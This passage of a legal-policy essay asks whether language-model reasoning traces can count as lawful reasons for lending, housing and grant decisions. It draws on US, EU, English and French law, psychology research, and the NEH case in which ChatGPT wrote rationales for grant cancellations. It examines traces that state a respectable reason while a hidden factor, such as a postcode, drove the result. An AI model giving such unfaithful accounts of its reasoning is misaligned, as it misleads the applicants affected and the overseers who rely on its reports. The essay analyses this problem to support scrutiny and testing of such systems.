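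The duty remains because neither circular created it. The regulation and its commentary contain no exception for complicated models, so a lender that cannot find out why its model rejected an applicant still cannot write a lawful notice. With the circulars withdrawn, lenders and applicants no longer have a clear official statement of that conclusion. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) argues that lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in litigation. The CFPB called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" (quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*) but decided not to rely on the documents in the meantime.

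The trade column *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) describes a "Circular 2026-03" with much the same content as Circular 2022-03. The column may have misnumbered the older circular, so lenders should see the document before treating it as new guidance. Federal guidance also covers how banks manage the risks of their models, but according to Monitaur, which sells AI governance software, it excludes generative AI.

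### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in 2024, postponed it, and repealed it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The new law drops the original requirement for impact assessments, which Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links to concerns about overregulation.

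The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers tools that "materially influence" decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, loans, insurance and public benefits. A tool that ranks people can qualify even if an official makes the final choice, so the law covers more decisions shared between humans and machines than Article 22 of the GDPR does. It does not cover a tool that only summarises files for a human reviewer. The housing tool from the earlier example would qualify based on what it does, though a city might argue that the city is not "a person doing business in Colorado".

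The statute's examples of records are version identifiers, change logs and documentation of mitigation measures. These would help an investigator establish which model refused the borrower, but not why it did so. After an unfavourable decision, the deployer has 30 days to describe the decision and the tool's role in it. The person can then ask for the tool's name, version and developer, and for the categories and sources of the personal data it used. They can also have incorrect data corrected and, where commercially reasonable, have a human reconsider the decision.

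That reviewer needs enough information to understand "the principal factors used to generate the output", and must not simply default to the output. Reviewers will probably be tempted to take those factors from the trace. In the loan example, they would then judge whether the refusal was responsible lending without knowing that it depended on a change of address.

The Colorado attorney general's draft rules of August 2026 would add a duty to give reasons. Ogletree Deakins (2026) reports that notices would have to state the principal reasons "with specificity" and describe the roles of the tool and any human reviewers. According to Byte Back (2026), a general reference to internal standards or policies would be insufficient, so companies could not simply cite "responsible lending" in Colorado either. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment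 Decisions* (2026) concludes that employers could not use a tool whose vendor cannot supply the principal reasons for an individual output. If the final rules keep this requirement, a duty close to Regulation B's would extend from lending to hiring, housing and insurance, and companies would need evidence of how they identified each reason.

The final rules, which the law requires by 1 January 2027, may differ from the draft. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* lists the public hearing for 26 October 2026. A lender's federal notice will satisfy Colorado law only if it also contains what the state requires. The notice that gives "length of residence" would therefore have to mention the model too.

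### Assessments in California and in Congress

California's rules focus on the system before anyone uses it on a particular person. Since January 2026, businesses have had to assess the risks of certain uses of personal data, including automated decisions. *California Finalizes Pivotal CCPA Regulations on AI Cyber Audits and Risk Governance*, a law firm's summary, says that a senior executive must certify the assessment, which aims to restrict or prohibit processing whose privacy risks outweigh its benefits. Companies must send the state privacy agency an attestation and a summary by 1 April 2028, according to the CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025), so the agency may receive nothing about these assessments for more than two years after the duty began unless it asks.

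Tests of how address histories affect a lender's model would be more useful in such an assessment than sample traces, as they would be in technical documentation under the EU AI Act.

Further duties begin in California on 1 January 2027 for businesses that use automated tools in major decisions. Mondaq's *CPPA Adopts ADMT, Cybersecurity and Risk Assessment Regulations* lists financial services, housing, school admissions, employment and healthcare. People will be able to ask how such a tool is used and opt out of it, with some exceptions. The duties cover only tools that fully or substantially replace human decision-making, so a company with serious human review may have none of these duties. The refused borrower may get little from California's rules even where there is no human review. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026), California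 exempts much of the data that federal financial privacy law covers, and Colorado's law reaches data that California exempts.

A federal duty to assess the impact of automated decision systems has only been proposed. The *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025*, which Senator Ron Wyden introduced in June 2025, would direct the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to require these assessments. According to *H.R. 5511*, Legisletter's summary of the House version, companies with more than $50 million in revenue would have to test their systems before and after launch and report to the FTC. State attorneys general could sue over violations, according to BillTrack50.

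Supporters have introduced versions of this bill since 2019. At the end of August 2026, LegiScan's page on the *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* showed the House version still in committee, with 31 sponsors, all Democrats. The Senate version was also still in committee. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

### New York City's audit of outcomes

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers and employment agencies from using certain automated hiring tools unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, the results are public and candidates have received notice, according to Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023*. The law does not require employers or agencies to explain their decisions.

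An independent auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial and ethnic group, and combinations of these. The ratio is the group's selection rate divided by that of the most frequently selected group. If a tool selects 180 of 600 men and 80 of 400 women, the rates are 30% and 20%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.67. The employer must publish the ratio, but the law sets no minimum, so an employer with a low ratio may keep using the tool. Other discrimination laws still apply.

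### What statistics reveal and what a trace reveals

Each of the 320 women that tool rejected might have a trace containing a respectable reason. As with the city's postcodes, the disparity appears only when someone compares the groups. An auditor can find it without trusting any of the traces, which is the main advantage of outcome statistics over stated reasons.

But an audit can miss a strong effect if it doesn't measure the factor responsible. For example, the lender's model might approve 80% of applicants who have not moved recently and 60% of those who have. If recent movers make up 30% of one ethnic group and 10% of another, the approval rates for the two groups are 74% and 78%, an impact ratio of 0.95. An auditor who compared only ethnic groups would see nearly equal approval rates, although a recent move cuts an applicant's chances of approval by a quarter. The audit also wouldn't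 show which reason belonged in the borrower's notice.

A single trace might show that the model counted the applicant's rent twice, or assumed that a woman of her age would soon stop working. One such error in 10,000 decisions would hardly affect the statistics, but the trace would give her good grounds for a complaint. The lender could correct the rent figure and rerun the case to see whether the mistake affected the result.

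Federal lending rules have recently moved away from statistics. Regulation B recognised an "effects test" until 21 July 2026, when a new rule removed it, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Under the test, a neutral practice could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group. The CFPB had already stopped using the test in supervision and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026) argues that removing the test breaks with fifty years of consistent authority. The Fair Housing Act and state laws still allow claims over unequal effects, as KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* notes, so mortgage lenders in particular cannot ignore their statistics.

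National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Final Rule Reshapes Fair Lending Enforcement Under ECOA* (2026) says that, in practice, the rule shifts risk from statistical outcomes to how lenders make and document decisions. Lenders therefore have a reason to save traces that read well. Examiners should be more suspicious of these traces, because a trace that never mentions a protected characteristic provides almost no direct evidence of discrimination, however unequal the model's results.

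## What do courts require of an official's reasons?

If A sought judicial review of the housing decision, the court would ask whether the city acted lawfully. It would not usually decide who should have had the place. The outcome of a judicial review often depends on the reasons the public body gave. Judges developed their rules on reasons with human officials in mind. The rules require reasons to be adequate, to date from the time of the decision, to belong to whoever had the power to decide, and to be sincere. The city's trace could meet the first two requirements. It can meet the third only if an officer does real work on the decision, and nobody can tell from reading the trace whether it meets the fourth.

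### Judged on the reasons the agency gave

American courts review federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which requires them to set aside decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". The APA doesn't bind cities, although state courts often apply similar rules.

The central rule is older than the Act and comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). A company's managers had bought its preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering plans to reorganise it. The SEC found no fraud and accepted that the managers had paid a fair price, but it refused to let them convert those shares into stock in the new company, as other shareholders could. It thought that judges had long forbidden people in their position to trade at such a time.

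The Court found no such principle in the earlier judgments. The SEC then argued that its experience with reorganisations justified a strict rule. That might have been a good reason, but the Court would not uphold the order on that basis because the SEC hadn't relied on it when it made the order. Congress had asked the SEC to judge what was "fair and equitable", and a court that supplied a better reason would be making that judgment in the SEC's place. Justice Frankfurter described the SEC's task as "the application of ethical standards to particular sets of facts", so the leading case on official reasons also concerns moral reasoning.

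Courts treat agencies more strictly here than they treat legislatures or other judges. Stack (2007) points out in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* that courts regularly uphold statutes on grounds Congress never stated, and that an appeal court can affirm a judgment that rests on the wrong reasons. But an agency that loses under this rule can try again. The SEC gave a new rationale, reached the same result, and won when the case returned to the U.S. Supreme Court in 1947. A could likewise win in court and then lose the housing place a second time, for a properly stated reason.

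The standard for an adequate reason comes mainly from the U.S. Supreme Court's 1983 *State Farm* judgment. Courts have applied some form of the duty to give reasons for more than a century, and *State Farm* set out a demanding version of it, according to *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* (Pierce, 2026). The federal road safety agency had required new cars to have either airbags or automatic seatbelts. It then dropped the whole requirement, reasoning that drivers would detach the belts. The agency still believed that airbags saved lives, but its explanation did not mention the option of requiring airbags alone.

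The Court held that an agency must look at the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". It also listed the usual ways an agency fails: relying on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignoring an important aspect of the problem, and offering an explanation that contradicts the evidence or that no expert could plausibly accept. Secretly relying on A's old postcode would probably be the first kind of failure, if A could prove it.

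Courts also consider when the reasons were given. In *Overton Park*, a 1971 U.S. Supreme Court case, the Secretary of Transportation had approved a highway through a Memphis park without recording why. The government explained the decision in affidavits written for the lawsuit, and the lower courts relied on them. The Supreme Court called the affidavits "merely 'post hoc' rationalizations" and sent the case back for review on the full administrative record as it stood when the Secretary decided. If that record didn't reveal his reasons, the trial court could make the officials testify.

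Under that ruling, if an agency made findings at the time of its decision, a challenger must make a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour before a court will question the officials. An agency that files a model's four steps as its findings might therefore become harder to question than one that files nothing.

The Court restated the rule on timing in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of University of California* (2020). In September 2017 the acting head of the department, Elaine Duke, ended a programme that protected about 700,000 people who had come to the country as children, solely on the ground that it was unlawful. Nine months later, after courts had found that explanation inadequate, her successor Kirstjen Nielsen defended the decision with new reasons, including a preference for case-by-case decisions and the value of sending a message about enforcement.

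The U.S. Supreme Court refused to consider the new reasons. An agency may explain its original reasons more fully, or it may make a new decision, following any procedure required for that. Justice Kavanaugh thought the rule should bar after-the-fact reasons from the agency's lawyers, but not from its head. Chief Justice Roberts answered that "the problem is the timing, not the speaker". He wrote that people need to be able to respond promptly to the real reasons, and that a reason given before the lawsuit is less likely to be a convenient position for litigation.

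So if the city asked the model only after A complained to explain why B came first, an American court would give the model's answer little weight.

### An adequate reason that was not the real one

In all of those cases, the weakness was visible in the agency's own papers. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) is different, and is the closest precedent for an unfaithful trace. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had decided to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. His memo said that the Department of Justice wanted the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters.

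The Court held that the evidence supported the Secretary's choice and that his memo explained it reasonably. But the government had also agreed to add more than 12,000 pages of internal material to the record, and this material did not match the memo's account. The Secretary had begun working to restore the question about a week after taking office, with no hint of an interest in voting rights. His policy director saw it as his own job to "find the best rationale". Staff approached two other offices before the Secretary himself persuaded the Department of Justice to make the request.

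The Court concluded that the voting-rights reason "seems to have been contrived" and sent the decision back. It held that agencies must offer "genuine justifications for important decisions". The evidence of the problem came from other documents, which the staff had written for other purposes. The memo itself was well reasoned, so rereading it would not have exposed the problem.

The ruling is narrow. A court may not reject a stated reason merely because the agency had other, unstated ones, and in this case the only stated reason seemed to have played no real part. If the city's model weighed both the children and the postcode, A would struggle to win on this ground and would do better under discrimination law. Justice Thomas, in dissent, objected that the Court had never before struck down a decision solely because it doubted the sincerity of an adequate explanation. He also predicted that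 the record would almost never contain the evidence such a challenge needs. He is probably right, because few decisions produce a 12,000-page record, and a choice between two applicants for one room will not.

### How Europe, England and France differ

Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) requires EU legal acts to state the reasons on which they are based, and Article 41(2)(c) of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires the administration to give reasons for its decisions. Article 41 addresses the EU's own institutions. General principles of EU law place a similar duty on national authorities, but only when they apply EU law, so the duty would often not cover a city's housing decision.

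The Court of Justice gave its standard formula for a statement of reasons in Commission v Sytraval (C-367/95 P, 1998). The statement must disclose the institution's reasoning clearly and unequivocally, so that the people concerned can understand the decision and a court can review it. The detail required depends on the context. The person concerned must normally receive the reasons together with the decision. In Michel v Parliament (195/80, 1981), the Court held that an institution could not make up for missing reasons by providing them once the case was in court.

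The Court treats the statement of reasons as a matter of form and asks separately whether the reasons are correct, even though "the reasoning that the institution followed" sounds like a demand for faithfulness. A clear but false statement could therefore satisfy Article 296, and the Court could still annul the decision on its substance. EU law's counterpart to the census case is misuse of powers, where an institution acts mainly for a purpose other than the one it stated. Challengers have to prove this with objective, relevant and consistent evidence, and they rarely succeed.

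English law, by contrast, imposes no general duty to give reasons for administrative decisions, as the House of Lords, then the highest court, confirmed in Doody (1993). The court nevertheless ordered the Home Secretary to give reasons to prisoners serving mandatory life sentences when he set their minimum terms. Fairness required this because a prisoner who doesn't know the reasons can't tell whether the decision contains an error worth challenging. Judges have since widened the exceptions, and statutes require reasons for many of the remaining decisions, including many about homelessness.

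When officials have a duty to give reasons, courts usually apply the standard Lord Brown set out in South Bucks District Council v Porter (2004), a planning dispute over a mobile home on protected land. Reasons must be intelligible and adequate. They can be short, but the reader must be able to see why the decision-maker reached the result and how they resolved the main points in dispute. The reasons must not leave a substantial doubt about whether the decision-maker got the law wrong. A challenge to inadequate reasons fails unless they really disadvantaged the person bringing it.

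The leading English case on reasons given after a decision is Ermakov (1995), a housing case. A man told Westminster City Council that his family had left Greece because relatives were harassing them. The council refused help by letter, on the ground that the family could reasonably have stayed where they were. After he went to court, a housing officer swore that the real reason was that he had not been satisfied the harassment took place. The Court of Appeal did not let the council replace its original reason with this one. It held that later evidence should generally serve for "elucidation not fundamental alteration, confirmation not contradiction".

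The result is a little awkward for anyone who cares about faithful reasons, because the officer's affidavit may well have been true, and the court would then have held the council to a reason that was never the real one. The judges accepted this because they wanted councils to state their true reasons at the start. A city that issued the four steps as its reasons, and later found by testing that the postcode had decided the ranking, would be in a similar position. It could not save the decision by disclosing the postcode's role, which would be worse for its case than the stated reasons anyway.

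France has gone furthest in regulating the algorithm itself. In June 2018 the Constitutional Council, which reviews French legislation, approved a law that let public bodies make more individual decisions by algorithm alone, but it attached conditions (decision 2018-765 DC). The public body must control the system and any changes to it well enough to explain to the person affected, in detail and intelligibly, how the system handled their case. It may not rely solely on an algorithm whose workings it can't disclose because of a protected secret, or on one that can revise its own rules without the body's control and approval.

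The ban on self-revising systems would probably not catch the city's tool, since a downloaded model doesn't change while it is in use. The obstacle is the duty to explain, as it was under the GDPR, because the city can't show that the four steps describe how the system treated A. A French city could avoid the condition by having an officer decide, because the ruling covers only decisions that rest on the algorithm alone. It therefore matters what an officer has to do before the decision counts as the officer's own.

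### Four tests for a trace

The judgments come from different legal systems, and no single court applies all four tests in this form, but the tests are a fair summary of what judges look for.

| Test | What the court asks | The city's trace |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate | Do the reasons connect the facts to the choice and deal with the main issues? | Probably passes |
| Contemporaneous | Did the reasons exist when the body decided? | Passes, if the city stored it securely |
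| The decision-maker's own | Did the person with the power to decide consider the case and adopt these reasons? | Fails unless an officer did so |
| Sincere | Are these the reasons that actually led to the decision? | Unknown |

A court can apply the first test by comparing the trace with the application forms. Step 4 addresses the main issue between A and B by weighing the risk to B's children against A's longer wait, and its facts are right. If A had also reported a serious illness and the trace omitted it, a judge could see the omission, and the reasons would fail the test.

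This test doesn't measure faithfulness, and a faithful reason can still be a very bad one. The Regulatory Review's *AI as 'Arbitrary' Intelligence* describes an Arkansas program for assessing disabled patients that cut an amputee's home care because the patient had no "foot problems". That seems to have been the actual basis for the cut. A language model would rarely write something so obviously foolish, so its output is more likely to pass the first test and gives a judge less evidence to work with.

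A trace easily passes the second test because the model writes it before the decision is made. But courts care about timing mainly because it suggests whether the reasons are honest. An official who writes down reasons when no lawsuit is expected has less cause to shape them for a judge than one who writes an affidavit during a lawsuit. A model can produce a presentable justification for any decision in seconds, before any dispute arises, so an early date is much weaker evidence that its reasons are genuine.

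In American law, the third test comes from a long dispute over livestock dealers' fees at the Kansas City stockyards. According to LexPlug's summary of the 1936 judgment, *Morgan v. United States*, the officer who makes the final determination must personally consider the evidence and arguments and can't delegate that duty entirely to staff. English law is less strict and generally lets civil servants decide in a minister's name, but they too are people the law has authorized to decide. No law gives the city's model the power to allocate housing, so its trace doesn't legally count as anyone's reasons until an officer adopts it.

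The fourth test is harder to apply here because the officials in the census case knew they were being insincere, whereas a housing officer who signs the four steps may believe every word. Whether the children are the real reason for the decision depends on what the officer did. If the officer read both files and would have put B first without the model, the postcode made no difference to the outcome, and an unfaithful trace did no harm. But the officer might just as readily have accepted a ranking that put A first, with a fluent paragraph about eleven weeks of waiting. In that case the model's ranking decided the outcome, and A cannot learn the reason for that ranking from the officer's sincere belief in the four steps.

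The city could find out which kind of officer it has by giving officers old cases with the ranking reversed and a matching rationale attached, then counting how often they object.

### May an agency let a model write its reasons?

Lawyers have started to argue about this, mostly in short essays, several of which appeared in a *Yale Journal on Regulation* symposium on AI and the APA. They disagree in part about which of the four tests matters most.

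In *Iterative Reasoning, Arbitrary Results*, Ping argues that a model agencies rely on should reach decisions that fit the evidence, explain them in enough detail for someone else to replicate the result, and give explanations that match the process it followed. Ping concentrates on the last requirement, faithfulness, and derives it from *Chenery*, which bars agencies from defending themselves with after-the-fact justifications. Ping doubts that current reasoning traces meet this requirement.

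The conclusion is attractive, but *Chenery* is an imperfect basis for it. That case holds an agency to the reasons it gave at the time. An agency that gives the model's four steps as its reasons, and defends those same reasons in court, has complied, however the model actually reached its answer. The census case is better authority for Ping's view. The Regulatory Review compares that case to the possibility that a model's stated reason is not its actual one, which resembles pretext. But a judge would have to extend the census ruling from officials who contrive a reason to officials who honestly pass on a wrong one. Some judges would, reasoning that the public is misled equally in both cases. Others would follow Justice Thomas and stay with the text.

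Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*, argues that even a faithful trace would not be enough, because reasons must come from a person who has done the reasoning. His main example is Nevada's plan to use a Google service in appeals over unemployment benefits. The tool would read hearing transcripts and evidence, then recommend a ruling with its own analysis, cutting the work from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would review and sign each ruling. Pasquale worries that referees will approve plausible text to keep up their case counts. An appeal court might then have to accept the result, since courts usually defer to a referee's findings of fact.

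Pasquale cites an Australian case, Tickner v Chapman, for legal support. A minister had to consider objections to a development on land that First Nations women regarded as sacred, and he relied on a summary of them. The judges held that he had to "apply his own mind" to the representations themselves. Pasquale accepts limits to this requirement. He agrees that a driver filmed passing a red light doesn't need a reasoned essay explaining the ticket, and that a computer can issue fishing licences as long as a person is available to hear appeals. He also concedes that a minister can't be expected to read every one of 700 pages.

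Pasquale argues partly that a model only predicts words and has no felt experience of the hardship a refusal causes. That is a moral argument about who should judge people, and a court could accept or reject it without deciding what the law requires of an official's reasons. His legal argument doesn't depend on it. The statute in Tickner gave the task to the minister, so a summary by a wise and compassionate assistant would have been just as insufficient. The legal argument is harder to apply in American law, which puts more weight on the explanation than on the act of considering. Pasquale notes that American law also lacks a British and Australian doctrine that lets people challenge officials who surrender their discretion.

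Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, nonetheless argue that the APA requires human involvement. Their example is a proposal by DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit, to use AI to help rescind half of all federal regulations. The proposal allowed twelve minutes for a person to review an AI-generated plan to repeal a rule, and a hundredth of a second for each public comment. They argue that an agency that merely approved the output would have abandoned its duty to deliberate, and would risk a finding that its reasons were "contrived". It would also have to explain how it chose, prompted and checked the model, as agencies already must when they rely on mathematical models.

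The twelve minutes make this an easy case, as Ascher and Lewis acknowledge. They call the analysis provisional and admit that pure rubber-stamping may turn out to be unrealistic. They also write about general rules, which agencies are supposed to deliberate over for months, whereas a housing officer might reasonably spend twelve minutes on A and B. It matters more whether the officer opened the application forms during that time or read only the model's text.

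Coglianese, in *AI, Taxi Drivers, and Administrative Law*, is the most open to automation. He argues that almost nothing in administrative law rules out relying on a well-tested tool, even for fundamental tasks, provided the agency keeps ultimate responsibility. He adds that if an agency can show that an algorithm outperforms people at a task, deliberately refusing to use it would almost certainly be arbitrary. On this view, the agency justifies a decision by justifying its tool, and the text the model writes about each case matters much less.

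But Coglianese limits this to tasks where someone can check the tool's answers against experience. He asked ChatGPT what the federal limit for ozone in the air should be, and it confidently recommended lowering it from 70 parts per billion to 60. The Environmental Protection Agency sets essentially one such limit per pollutant, so nobody can work out how often the model gets them right, and officials would have to do the ordinary analysis themselves.

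The housing tool falls between his two categories. The city makes the same kind of choice hundreds of times a year, which allows plenty of testing. The city can check whether the tool reads dates correctly, follows the city's written policy and treats districts alike, but it can't score the tool on whether two small children should outweigh five extra weeks of waiting, because no later event proves one answer right. The council has to settle that in its policy, or an officer has to in the individual case. A good test record would also leave A without an explanation of this decision.

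In *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*, Orbea and Froude propose that judges apply more scrutiny when a statute leaves the agency many value judgments, when AI does substantive work such as drafting or analysis, and when the subject affects people's rights or safety. Judges would apply less to a tool that only retrieves facts for an expert. By these standards the city's tool deserves close attention, because it ranks people for shelter and writes out the moral argument for the result. The factors are a sensible guide to how worried a judge should be, but they don't identify the evidence that would resolve the worry.

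An American judgment on cancelled humanities grants has since confronted some of these questions with reasons that ChatGPT wrote.

### Officials misreport their motives too

Defenders of the city's trace have a good counterargument, which is that a model shouldn't have to meet a higher standard than a housing officer. Courts routinely accept reasons from human officials without checking that those reasons caused the decision, even though there is plenty of evidence that people are bad at identifying their own motives.

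The stockyards dispute returned to the U.S. Supreme Court in *United States v. Morgan* (1941), after the dealers' lawyers had questioned the Secretary of Agriculture in court about how he reached his decision, including how much of the record he had read and why he disregarded a memo from one of his officials. The Court held that the Secretary should never have been questioned this way. It was not a court's job "to probe the mental processes of the Secretary", any more than it would be to cross-examine a judge about a judgment. The litigation had also established that an official must consider the evidence personally, but this ruling generally stops anyone from checking whether he did.

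The psychological evidence begins with *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In one of its studies, passers-by chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The share choosing each pair rose from left to right (12%, 17%, 31% and 40%), so position had a large effect. Asked for their reasons, people mentioned things like the knit or the feel of the fabric. Nobody mentioned position, and virtually everyone denied its influence when the researchers suggested it. The study had only 52 participants, and choosing stockings isn't much like allocating housing. Smith and Miller argued in 1978 that people may report their reasons better when a task is new to them and holds their attention.

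Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, similarly argued that a moral judgment usually comes from a quick intuition, and that the person then looks for arguments to support it. He drew on interviews about a brother and sister who have sex once, in secret, with contraception and no ill effects. Many people condemned it, gave reasons that the story had already ruled out, and kept condemning it after they ran out of reasons. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) found that many people answer this way because they don't believe that no harm would follow. If so, the reasons people gave may have been the real basis for their judgments.

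A later experiment by Wheatley and Haidt (2005) comes closer to the postcode problem because the researchers introduced the cause themselves. They hypnotised people to feel disgust at an ordinary word, then asked them to judge short stories, some of which contained the word. The word tended to make judgments harsher. Some participants condemned a student representative who had only tried to pick discussion topics that everyone would like, and one explained that the representative seemed to be "up to something".

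In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in Sweden to rate, on a clipboard survey, how far they agreed with twelve moral statements. One was about whether the government should be allowed to monitor e-mail and internet traffic on a large scale. A concealed strip of paper then reversed the meaning of two statements while leaving the ratings in place, so a person who had supported a ban now appeared to oppose one. The researchers asked participants to read some of the statements aloud and explain their answers.

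Of the 160 participants, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view, and 53% argued unequivocally at least once for the opposite of what they had originally marked. They weren't lying when they gave fluent moral reasons for an opinion contrary to the one they had expressed a few minutes earlier. The experiment shows that a person's sincere, coherent moral argument is weak evidence of what produced their answer, which is the same complaint made about traces. It doesn't show that officials never know why they decide things, since 31% of the participants caught both changes, and a survey in a park has lower stakes than a housing decision.

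The usual answer is that courts have never relied only on officials' own accounts of their reasons. An official who gives a false reason can be questioned, at least when the record is bare or there are strong signs of bad faith. Officials who lie risk their jobs and reputations, and those who lie under oath risk prosecution. People who make decisions in organisations also leave other documents. The census case depended on such documents, because the Secretary's memo was persuasive but his staff's messages showed how they had gone looking for a reason.

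A trace has none of these supports by itself. A lawyer can question the model, but its answers will be newly written text, open to the same doubt as the trace. No penalty gives the model a reason to be careful. There are also no earlier, franker messages from the model to colleagues, so a court has nothing to compare the trace with unless the city kept other records or ran tests.

This answer works against deliberate deception but much less well against honest error. Cross-examination can expose a lie, but it would not have helped the participants in the Swedish survey, who believed what they were saying. Threats of punishment don't improve people's insight into their own minds. The supports are also rarer than the argument implies. Even in the census case, the Secretary never gave a deposition, and a junior officer choosing between A and B would probably leave no record except a ticked box.

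An officer who signs a statement of reasons commits to it, can be told that it was wrong, and must then act differently next time or explain why not. Courts can tolerate some inaccuracy about motives because the officer takes on this responsibility. The city can't claim the same tolerance for a trace that no one has committed to, but it could if officers read the files and put their own names to reasons they are prepared to defend.

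Accuracy is easier to test in the model than in the officer. The city can rerun its model as often as it likes with A's postcode changed and everything else the same, but nobody can repeat an officer's decision that way. The rule in *Morgan* gives no good ground for refusing such tests, since it protects the independence of officials, and rerunning software doesn't intrude on anyone's thinking. The obstacle in an American court would be that review is limited to the administrative record, and tests that A's lawyers request after the decision were not in front of the officer at the time. A would be in a much better position if the city had run the tests before it used the tool and kept the results on file.

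## What did a court make of reasons written by ChatGPT?

In April 2025 the United States government cancelled more than 1,400 humanities grants worth over $100 million. For many of them, a government employee had asked ChatGPT whether the grant had anything to do with diversity, and ChatGPT had written a short rationale for each answer. On 7 May 2026 Judge Colleen McMahon ruled the cancellations unlawful in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*. The rationales did not justify the cancellations, but she used the saved prompts, replies and emails to work out who had chosen the grants and how.

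In American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities, scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and individual grant holders sued the Endowment (NEH), a federal agency that pays for research, books and archives. Outside experts first review proposals for NEH grants. The chair, who by law awards the grants, then normally hears from a council that includes 26 private citizens. Adam Wolfson, who had worked at the agency for about twenty years, could remember it cancelling only a couple of grants.

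### From a prompt to a cancelled grant

In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), among other subjects. NEH staff rated each existing grant's connection to those subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. Two men from DOGE, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then took over. Neither had worked in government or with grants before.

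Fox wanted more grants to cancel, so he turned to the ones staff had marked "not applicable". For each one, he gave ChatGPT the short description from a spreadsheet and the same prompt. He asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and told the model to reply factually in under 120 characters, starting with yes or no, followed by a brief explanation. Fox did not define DEI, and he admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. He and Cavanaugh never read the grant applications.

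The prompt required the answer before the explanation, so every explanation was a post hoc rationalisation by design. Any hidden reasoning the model did before replying does not appear in the replies McMahon quotes.

One of the grants was for a history of how the plastics industry pressed city officials to rewrite building and waste codes. ChatGPT answered yes, summarised the history in one sentence and added "#DEI". The summary is accurate, but nothing in it concerns diversity. The reply also exceeded the length limit, at nearly 180 characters. Another project used specialised imaging to recover damaged ancient writings attributed to Moses, and ChatGPT's rationale was one sentence linking the project to "Jewish thought". A third planned to digitise books with movable flaps from a medical history library, keeping the flaps usable on screen. ChatGPT described this as "promoting inclusivity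 in digitization efforts".

Fox merged the replies with the staff ratings in spreadsheets that marked each grant yes or no and had a column headed "DEI Rationale". Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chair, received the spreadsheets but did not know that ChatGPT had written the rationales. He later testified that AI was not an appropriate tool for choosing grants to cancel. Under oath, he rejected several of the rationales that lawyers showed him and said that the one about the flap books "mischaracterizes the grant".

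On 1 April 2025 McDonald objected to some of the cancellations, writing to Fox that there was no justification for cancelling a grant if the stated rationale showed no DEI component. But he also wrote, "it's your decision", and Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected the recommendation. McDonald knew the field and could see that the rationales were weak, but this made no difference because he could not overrule the people using them. The same could happen to a housing officer who spots a mistake in the four steps but has no real power to change the ranking.

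The grant holders never saw the rationales. One version of the cancellation letter said their grant no longer served the agency's priorities and that NEH was redirecting money towards the President's agenda. It also said the grant "materially fails to comply" with its terms, although DOGE had not checked whether any recipient had complied. DOGE staff drafted and sent the letters, and someone other than McDonald typed his signature. A scholar who wanted to contest the decision would have had to respond to a letter that mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT.

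It is also unclear how many cancellations depended on ChatGPT's answers. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation, and only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived. Wolfson testified that Fox and Cavanaugh made clear they wanted to cancel any grant that didn't fit the new administration's priorities, whether or not it related to DEI. When nearly every grant will be cancelled, "Yes" and "No" will often lead to the same result. McMahon nevertheless counted the rationales among the tools DOGE used to select grants, along with keyword searches and the date of the award.

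### What the saved material proved

The government first gave the court 27 documents and said they were the complete administrative record. None mentioned ChatGPT or keyword searches. In December 2025 McMahon ruled that the record was incomplete because it didn't explain how the government had selected the grants or what information it had looked at. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, the government produced about 3,700 more documents in January 2026. In February McMahon ordered it to hand over another 96 that it had withheld as privileged.

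The new material changed the result on one of the main claims. In July 2025, when McMahon had no detailed information about DOGE's role, she found that the grant holders had not shown they were likely to prove that DOGE acted without legal authority. With the fuller record, she decided that claim in their favour without a trial.

| Evidence | What it showed the judge |
|---|---|
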